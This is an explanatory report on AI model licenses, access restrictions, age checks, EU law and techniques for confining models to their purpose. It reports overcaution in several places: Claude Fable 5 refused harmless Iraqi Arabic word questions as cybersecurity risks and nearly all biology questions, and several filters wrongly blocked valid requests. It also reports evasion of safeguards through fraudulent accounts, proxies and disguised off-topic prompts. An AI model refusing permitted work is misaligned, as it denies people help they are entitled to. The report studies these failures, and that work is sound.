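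BLOOM's license prohibits using the model to give medical advice, interpret medical results or produce information for immigration or asylum procedures. A health worker who relied on BLOOM for advice about the tuberculosis tablets would probably break the license. The license does not restrict languages, so a company could offer the model in Chitumbuka even if it worked badly in that language. Anyone who passes BLOOM on must impose the same restrictions on the next user, but BigScience cannot see what people do with their copies.

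Other developers have written their own versions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) compares several popular licenses with 25 standard clauses and finds that developers have added, removed and reworded clauses. A company that combines two models may therefore have to follow two different lists of banned uses.

Most popular downloadable models have no such list. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 have permissive open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. About 21% have a use policy, in a custom license or, for Google's Gemma models, in a separate document.

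Adding a use policy to a permissive license may not legally restrict how people use a model. The paper argues that the rights Apache 2.0 grants are too broad to allow limits on use. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the model that mistook rat poison for food in Hausa, under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy. If the argument is right, OpenAI would struggle to enforce that policy through the license.

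### Llama 4 in the European Union

Some licenses restrict use by location. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released in 2025 are multimodal. A company based in Berlin therefore has no license to build a German-language product on them, even though German is one of their 12 supported languages.

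The restriction covers developers but not their customers. Meta explains that an American company may sell EU customers a product built on these models, and that those customers may use it. An employee who lives in Paris may work with the models for an American employer, but not for a personal project.

Meta has tried to enforce the limit at the point of download. When Llama 3.2 came out in 2024, Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face refused downloads of the multimodal Llama models in the EU. A website operator can block European accounts or internet addresses, but cannot easily find out where a company has its principal place of business or stop someone from getting a copy elsewhere.

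### Why license terms get lost

Many people get language models only through third parties. For example, someone may fine-tune a Llama model and upload the result under the MIT license. If another developer then builds that version into an app, the app's users may never learn that Meta set conditions on the use of Llama.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licenses tended to become less restrictive as people adapted models. The restrictive licenses on the original models were mostly the Gemma, Llama and RAIL licenses. This is surprising because Gemma's license, for example, requires anyone who shares the model or an adapted version to include a copy of the terms.

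Even more license terms disappear when developers put models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that only 0.4% of software repositories kept the obligations of machine learning licenses that restrict use. For copyleft licenses, which require adapted versions to stay under the same terms, the figure was 25.3%.

The 0.4% figure probably overstates how often developers break the rules, because a developer can release their own code under the MIT license while the model inside keeps its original terms. The figure also doesn't show that anyone used a model for a banned purpose. But a company that finds the software and reads only its license is unlikely to learn about the model's restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and therefore advises rights holders to add a contract or control access.

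The legal basis for these licenses is also uncertain. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights, partly because they are functional and may lack a human author. If so, a developer could not sue for copyright infringement when someone used the weights in a banned way, and would have to rely on contract law. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloaded a relabeled copy from a third party may never have agreed to the original developer's terms.

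### Terms of service, countries and owners

A company that runs a model on its own computers has much more control. It can scan messages, block an answer or close an account without going to court. The user may open another account, but that takes effort and leaves new traces.

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it offers its services, and in July 2024 it began blocking more API traffic from places not on the list, including China. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. These rules restrict access by location and ownership, regardless of how well a model handles the user's language. A Mandarin speaker in Singapore can use Claude, but a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot.

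Country and ownership limits do not stop everyone. Internet addresses reveal a user's approximate location, but a virtual private network can disguise it. Ownership is harder to check because a company can hide its owners behind other companies or buy access through a reseller. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. In a February 2026 post, it said these attempts used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and commercial proxy services that resold access to Claude.

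On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Most Americans therefore lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, even though the order allowed them to use it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

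### How ChatGPT estimates age

Anyone can enter a false birth date, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages from their behavior. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the kinds of signals the system may use:

- The general topics a person talks about.
- The times of day when they use ChatGPT.
- How and when they use the account.
- How long the account has existed.

None of these signals proves a person's age. A nurse on night shifts and a teenager may both use ChatGPT late in the evening. The signals could also work less well in some languages or countries, but OpenAI gives no results by language.

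If OpenAI's system predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's birth date. The account stays active, but ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Predictions can change, so OpenAI may move an adult into the teen version after months of normal use.

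An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never the selfie or ID, which Persona deletes within seven days. Once Persona verifies a user's age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on that account.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promises that wrongly classified adults "will always have a fast, simple way" to regain full access, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in the teen version and worried about giving up their privacy to leave it. OpenAI has also acknowledged on its help page that a fault showed some mobile users a verification option they could not use.

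### How accurate age checks are

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates on its help page, so outsiders can't tell how many minors the system misses or how many adults it restricts.

More is known about software that estimates age from photographs. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST tested six such programs. On a set of visa photos, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. An average error of three years is too large to reliably separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, which is a good reason to offer an ID check as well. The tests did not cover Persona's current system or OpenAI's predictions of age from behavior.

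Even low error rates can affect many people. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its system detects 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The system misses 10 minors and restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users are adults.

A company would need to publish both the share of minors its system detects and the share of adults it flags, because accuracy alone can mislead. The system here makes the right decision for 945 of the 1,000 users, so a company could advertise 94.5% accuracy, but a system that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate and protect no minors.

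The results also depend on how many minors use the app. The next table keeps the same two error rates.

| Minors among 1,000 users | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| 300 | 270 | 30 | 35 | 11% |

An app used mostly for tax returns would mainly restrict adults, while the same system on a homework app would mainly restrict minors.

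Appeals correct some mistakes but can introduce others. If 27 of the 45 restricted adults in the original example appealed successfully, 18 would remain restricted. If nine of the 90 restricted minors also passed the check, perhaps with an older sibling's help, the number of minors with full access would rise from 10 to 19. A company therefore needs to measure errors both before and after appeals.

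The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. For an adult mistaken for a minor, losing romantic roleplay for a day is a small nuisance, but a minor the system misses may have the kind of conversation described in the Character.AI lawsuits. A fairly cautious system is reasonable when the restrictions are mild and appeals are easy, but a system that cut adults off completely would need much better evidence.

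### Child-safety rules for chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

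The additional duties depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never checks ages may have fewer of them. A second California law, AB 1043, addresses this gap. As signed in October 2025, it requires operating systems to send apps a user's age range from January 2027, and the developer of an app that receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age. The signal is based on the age entered during device setup, which could be false.

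Australia relies more directly on age checks. Industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 require companion chatbots capable of sexual or self-harm content to confirm users' ages before giving access to it. This gives minors more protection if the checks work, but it requires more adults to prove their age. New York's law on companion chatbots covers users of every age, so adults don't have to prove theirs. It requires a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

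None of these approaches guarantees that a safeguard works in every language. An operator could have a good procedure for suicidal thoughts expressed in English but miss the same thoughts in Khmer.

### Access tiers for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access tiers can select a much smaller group of users than an age check does. Anthropic used such tiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two products used the same underlying model but had different safeguards.

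| Version | Who could use it at launch | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | Classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model |
| Mythos 5 | Approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Planned biology program | Selected life scientists | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, cybersecurity safeguards kept |

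When Fable's classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user. Anthropic also required customers to let it store their messages for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse that developed over many requests.

A good argument for selecting users this way is that a request to find a flaw in a hospital's software looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or a thief. Checking the sender's identity and role helps tell them apart. Approved organizations can then use the model's strongest abilities for defense, while everyone else keeps a very capable model for other work. A developer can also lift only the safeguards a group needs lifted, as in the planned biology program.

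But the public version was significantly worse for some users. Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most people would hardly notice them. A biologist, however, might encounter them all day, because at launch Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions when the testing company Vals AI evaluated it. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. Counting refusals as wrong lowered Fable's average across Vals AI's main set of tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the average barely reflected the loss for scientists.

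Selecting users also gives a company, and sometimes a government, the power to decide whose work deserves the best tools. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 after the suspension in June were American ones that the US government had approved. A large company can probably prove its identity and purpose more easily than a small hospital in Nigeria, even if the hospital needs more help against cyberattacks. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so independent testers could not evaluate it.

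Misuse can still happen after approval. An employee may abuse their access, or someone may steal the account. Anthropic can review stored messages and withdraw access, but it may discover the misuse only after it has caused harm.

Tiers are most useful when an ability is dangerous in the wrong hands, a small group needs it and other users can get a good substitute. Ordinary medical information does not meet these conditions, because many of the people who need it most have no institution to vouch for them. If a developer used tiers for this information, it should at least publish the criteria, decide applications quickly and let rejected applicants appeal.

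### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

In the European Union, a developer's description of its product can have legal consequences. The AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. A provider is roughly the organization that develops a system and offers it under its own name. According to the definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the intended purpose depends on sales materials and public statements as well as instructions and technical documents. A company that advertises a product for Turkish speakers may therefore find it hard to argue later that the product was not intended for use in Turkish.

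The act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. This includes use in good faith. If a hospital in Berlin installs an assistant meant only for German, some patients will predictably write in Turkish, which would be misuse under the act.

These definitions matter most for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of such a system to supply clear instructions for use. They must cover, among other things:

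- The system's intended purpose.
- Its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.
- Risks from foreseeable misuse.
- Its performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate".

Under these rules, a provider that knows its system makes more mistakes in Turkish should tell the Berlin hospital. But the instructions are for the hospital, not its patients. A provider that has never tested the system in Turkish may have little to report, although it should still mention the problem if it could foresee it.

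These requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of formal amendments to the act, postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates its adoption to June 16, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to July 27. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act and from August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws.

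Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems. Their providers have a simpler duty to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. Users who read such a notice may still not know that the assistant performs poorly in a language such as Maltese.

### The AI literacy duty

The AI Act also requires providers and deployers to help their staff understand AI. Originally, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since the amendments, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

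*AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains what the duty means in practice. The duty applies to organizations of every size and covers contractors who use AI on their behalf. Organizations must consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not need a particular course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

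This flexibility lets a hospital teach nurses about the mistakes they are likely to meet, including those in their patients' languages. But the law also allows training that may achieve little. In the Estonian experiment, students who read a longer text about ChatGPT made slightly worse decisions overall. An employer could hand out a similar text and record it as a measure to support AI literacy.

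The duty covers only people who work for an organization or act on its behalf, which leaves out most of the public. A company that offers a free app, for example, has to support its employees' AI literacy but not its customers'.

### When a developer can exclude the EU

A developer may prefer to keep a model out of the EU instead of following these rules. This is simple if neither the model nor any product built on it reaches the EU, but harder when another company adds the model to a product and sells that product there.

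Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer that first supplies a model outside the EU normally counts as its provider in the EU if a customer later sells a product containing the model there. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU and its integration into products intended for the EU. A customer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties.

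Llama 4's restriction probably falls short of this standard. It limits what European developers can do, but Meta explicitly allows companies based elsewhere to sell products containing the model in the EU, which a full exclusion would have to forbid.

Developers who restrict the use of their models can also lose some legal benefits. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless their models pose what it calls systemic risks. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a license does not qualify if it requires companies to get extra permission once they pass a certain number of users, as Llama's does at 700 million monthly users. A developer can still qualify if it verifies users for safety reasons, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

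The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that this interpretation is not legally binding, so a court could disagree, but the Commission will use it to guide enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether any law requires a model to work in users' languages

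The AI Act does not explicitly require systems to work adequately in the languages people use. Its rules for high-risk systems come closest, by requiring appropriate accuracy and instructions that disclose foreseeable limits. A regulator could argue that a patient-sorting system used in Berlin is not accurate enough if it often misunderstands Turkish. But the act sets no minimum score for any language, and a provider could try to avoid that argument by limiting the system's intended purpose to use in German.

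Adapting a model to another language usually does not make a company the provider of a new model. The Commission suggests a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The Jais Team added 201.5 billion training tokens to K2 Horizon's 22 trillion, an increase of less than 1%. If computing power rose in proportion to tokens, the team could have added more than 30 times as many without reaching the threshold. A company may still have duties as the provider of a product built on the model.

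Consumer law, which the AI Act leaves in place, can also apply to claims about language support. A company that advertised reliable medical advice in Hausa while knowing that its product often failed could be misleading customers. This gives companies a reason to make accurate claims, but a company that promised nothing about Hausa would face little liability. Rules based on claims could even encourage developers to declare fewer languages without improving any of them.

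A US health rule adopted in 2024 came closer to a language requirement. Under the rule, health providers that receive federal money had to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical texts. This made the hospital or clinic responsible rather than the model's developer, and it required a check of the translation rather than a minimum score for the software. The approach is practical because the hospital knows which languages its patients speak and which texts could harm them if mistranslated. It would be much harder to apply to someone at home who asks a free app about tuberculosis tablets, because there is no institution to arrange the check.

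## Confining a deployed model to its purpose

Companies that build products on a general model usually want it to do much less than it can. A bank's chatbot should explain a fee but not write a poem. Researchers use the term "scoping" for making a model answer only requests that fit its purpose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should answer only questions about the settings and documentation of a clinical research platform. Recommending a treatment could break regulations or professional rules, even if the advice was correct.

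A deployer can write instructions, add a filter or change the model itself. Many companies use a closed model through an API and cannot access its internals, so they depend mainly on instructions and filters.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest method is to describe the purpose in the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt stated the assistant's role, what it should answer and refuse, and a standard reply for everything else. Each assistant then received valid requests and unrelated exam questions. These are some of the results in English.

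| Model | Valid requests accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

A good system prompt was nearly enough to keep the strongest models of 2025 on topic, but not enough for many smaller ones. Mistral refused more than a quarter of valid requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost anything. Most models did much worse when the researchers disguised off-topic questions as relevant ones, so instructions alone offer weak protection against deliberate evasion.

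Exam questions are also easier to recognize as off-topic than messages in real conversations, and longer instructions do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Liu and colleagues studied teachers' chatbots in real use and found that they skipped a required step in more than half of the conversations, even though their instructions had a median length of 500 words.

### Filters before and after the model

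A classifier can check the user's message before the model answers, which saves the computation of generating an off-topic reply. A classifier can also check the answer itself and catch a reply that drifts off topic after a valid question.

The filter in OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* uses a second language model to compare a text with the deployer's written description of the business. The deployer also sets a threshold for how confident the second model must be before the filter acts.

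A company can instead train its own small classifier, but before launch it has no real requests to train on. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, solved this problem for Singapore's government technology agency by using GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages. They used some of the pairs to train classifiers that judge whether a message fits a given system prompt, so one classifier can serve many products.

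The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on invented messages kept out of training, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o given only instructions. F1 combines the share of off-topic messages caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The classifier gives each message a probability of being off-topic, and the agency's products typically act on a message when that probability is above a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. A lower threshold catches more off-topic messages but blocks more valid ones.

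Real messages appear to be much harder to filter than invented ones. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a similar filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They tested it on 200 real messages, of which 46 were off-topic. Its macro F1, an average of the scores for valid and off-topic messages, was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 with a prompt. The filter classified 76% of the messages correctly, but one that let everything through would have been right for 77%. The test was small, but it gives good reason to distrust a score of 0.99 on invented data.

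Describing the scope more clearly can reduce both missed requests and wrongful blocks. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers that decide whether a coding agent may take an action. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorized had these effects:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
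|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% to 8% | 42% to 2% |
| Codex | 92% to 20–26% | 10% to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% to 20% | 29% to 2% |

Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not achieve this. In Claude Code, the stronger model missed fewer out-of-scope actions, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions. That test concerned permission to change files rather than topic limits, and it covered only 24 out-of-scope actions. Still, rewriting a vague scope costs little, so a deployer should try it before paying for a larger filter.

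### Changing the model

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, made the early systematic comparison of scoping methods. They used small models from three families (Mistral, Granite and Llama) and tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, summarizing, answering questions and running simple programs. For each experiment, they chose some tasks to accept and others to reject. Besides a system prompt, they tested four basic methods:

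- Fine-tuning trains the model to give correct answers to valid requests and "I cannot answer that" to off-topic ones.
- Preference training shows the model both replies to each request. It learns to prefer the answer for valid requests and the refusal for off-topic ones.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and decides whether to accept the request. The model itself does not change.
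- Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts the model's internal states when it reads an off-topic request.

Circuit Breakers minimizes α‖h(a) − h′(a)‖² + β max(0, cos(h(r), h′(r))). Here h and h′ are the model's internal states before and after training, a is an accepted request and r is a rejected one. The first term keeps the states for accepted requests close to the original. The second pushes the states for rejected requests away from their original direction until the old and new states are unrelated (a cosine of zero). The weights α and β change during training. The trained model often responds to off-topic requests with gibberish such as "words words TV", which a deployer would have to replace with a readable message.

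Yunis and colleagues measured how well the model answered valid requests, how often it wrongly refused them, and how often it refused off-topic requests. They reported separate results for the kinds of off-topic request included in training and for new kinds. In the experiment below, a Mistral model had to accept six kinds of language task. Its off-topic training examples covered only mathematics and running programs.

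| Method | Valid requests refused | Familiar off-topic kinds refused | New off-topic kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Almost every method taught the model to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples. Results on kinds of request absent from those examples are a better guide to real use, because no deployer can anticipate everything people will ask. Fine-tuning did worse on these new kinds than the system prompt alone. When the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected tasks, the off-topic examples covered six kinds of task, and the fine-tuned model refused 52% of requests of new kinds.

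That comparison also changed the accepted tasks, but experiments that varied only the off-topic examples supported the same conclusion. Fine-tuning worked best when these examples were varied, and Circuit Breakers did relatively well when the examples covered few kinds of request. The variety of examples mattered more than their number, since most methods worked reasonably well with as few as 128. Circuit Breakers was difficult to tune, and probes tended to refuse too many valid requests. No method was close to perfect against deliberate evasion.

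Activation steering changes a model's internal states as it runs, without retraining it. Lei and colleagues tried this with three small models. With steering, a Qwen bank assistant refused 70% of off-topic questions, up from 50%, but accepted only 91% of valid requests, down from 97%. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that also process images.

### Combining two filters

Because every method misses something, a deployer may use two filters and block a request if either one flags it. Suppose the first catches 90% of off-topic requests and wrongly blocks 2% of valid ones, while the second catches 80% and wrongly blocks 3%. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

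- Off-topic requests caught: 1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 98%.
- Valid requests blocked: 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%.

Adding the second filter cuts missed off-topic requests from 10% to 2% but more than doubles the number of valid requests blocked. If 900 of 1,000 requests are valid, the two filters together block 98 of the 100 off-topic requests and about 44 valid ones. A deployer could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. This would block only 0.06% of valid requests but catch only 72% of off-topic ones.

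Errors are rarely independent, because the same requests tend to be hard for both filters. Two classifiers may have learned from similar invented examples, use the same vague description of the scope, or be weak in the same language. In the next example, the filters have the same overall rates as before, and their errors are independent within each language.

| Language | Share of off-topic requests | First filter catches | Second filter catches | Together |
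|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 98% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Hausa | 20% | 58% | 32% | 71.4% |
| All requests | 100% | 90% | 80% | 94.2% |

The pair now misses nearly three times as many off-topic requests as the simple calculation predicts, and almost all of the missed requests are in Hausa. If the second filter caught only requests that the first had already caught, the combined rate would be no better than 90%. A deployer therefore has to test the filters together on the same requests and report the results for each language.

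Layered training methods can interact in a similar way. In the reversed experiment by Yunis and colleagues, the model refused none of the valid mathematics and programming requests after fine-tuning alone, 16% after Circuit Breakers alone, and 26% after both, applied one after the other.

### Other languages, dialects and everyday wording

Developers often build and test scoping tools in English. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments focus mainly on English. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) generates test messages using instructions that specify English only. A filter can therefore have an excellent published score that gives a deployer almost no evidence of how well the filter works in a language such as Hausa.

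Lei and colleagues also tested their assistants in Chinese and Hindi. Mistral 24B accepted 73% of valid requests in English but only 49% in Hindi. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted nearly all valid requests in Hindi, but it refused only 55% of off-topic questions, compared with 70% in English. Qwen-3 235B did almost equally well in both languages, so neither drop is inevitable.

A fix that works in English can also fail in another language. The researchers added to each message a reminder to focus on the system prompt. In English, this raised Mistral's acceptance of valid requests from 73% to 80%. In Hindi, it cut acceptance from 67% to 19%. The 67% differs from the figure above because it comes from a separate comparison. The same reminder made Llama much better at refusing off-topic questions in Hindi, but lowered its acceptance of valid requests by about 6 percentage points.

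Filters for AI agents show a similar pattern. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated only the user's request and left the agent's proposed action unchanged. Some mid-sized open models then blocked harmless actions up to 5 percentage points more often, while the strongest commercial models hardly changed. Casual wording and spelling mistakes in English had less effect than translation. The errors clustered on a few requests, so a particular request could fail nearly every time even if the average changed little.

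A model that handles a standard language well can still make errors in a dialect. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) asked 27 systems about everyday Iraqi Arabic words. Claude Fable 5 refused seven of the questions, including those about the words for "now", "good" and "tea house", labeling them cybersecurity risks. It refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems refused nothing in either. Claude Fable 5 refused for safety reasons, not because the questions were off topic, but a topic filter with little exposure to a dialect could make the same kind of mistake.

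Commercial filters now cover more languages, but coverage can differ between parts of one product. According to *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the filters are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". The basic topic filter covers only English, French and Spanish. A newer tier adds dozens of languages, including Hausa. AWS has tested the topic filter in Hausa but not tuned it specifically for the language, and the harmful-content filter does not support Hausa. A Hausa health app could therefore have a supported filter for off-topic questions but not for harmful content.

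Some deployers also want to limit which languages a model answers in. Lakara and colleagues mention a bank chatbot that must not answer in certain languages. A deployer could enforce such a rule with a language identifier, but the identifier may misclassify short messages or messages that mix Hausa and English.

### Refusals, warnings and referrals

Once a filter flags a request, the deployer must decide what the user sees. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection and a partial answer that gives only general information. The choice matters most for people whose requests were valid, because a direct refusal gives them neither an answer nor an explanation.

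Explaining a refusal helps a little. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when the system gave a reason, while the number of refusals made no significant difference overall. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models led up to a refusal with an explanation only about 3% of the time. Users also need to be able to read the explanation, and *IndicJR* (2026) found that some refusals of harmless requests in South Asian languages came back in English.

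Repeating the same refusal can also end a conversation without solving the user's problem. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends acknowledging what the user wants and offering a next step.

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | Requests plainly outside the purpose, such as a poem from a bank | Wrongly blocked users still get no help |
| Answer with a warning | Low-risk requests near the edge of the scope | Users may ignore the warning and act on a bad answer |
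| Referral to a person | Requests where a mistake could cause serious harm | Someone must be available and speak the user's language |
| Offer to switch language | Users who also know a supported language | It excludes everyone else |

A deployer can combine these responses by refusing only when the filter's score indicates near certainty, and asking a follow-up question or referring the user to a person when the score is in the middle. This reduces the harm from wrongful blocks without letting every doubtful request through. The cutoffs would need to differ by language, as with the confidence thresholds for Tamil.

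Suppose the health worker in northern Nigeria asks a clinic's appointment assistant whether the tuberculosis patient can stop taking the tablets. The question is outside the assistant's purpose, but if it only refuses, the patient might stop treatment. As in an emergency, a fixed message in Hausa written by a clinician would be safer. It could say not to stop the tablets without medical advice and give the number of a tuberculosis nurse. The clinic would also need a Hausa-speaking nurse to answer the phone.
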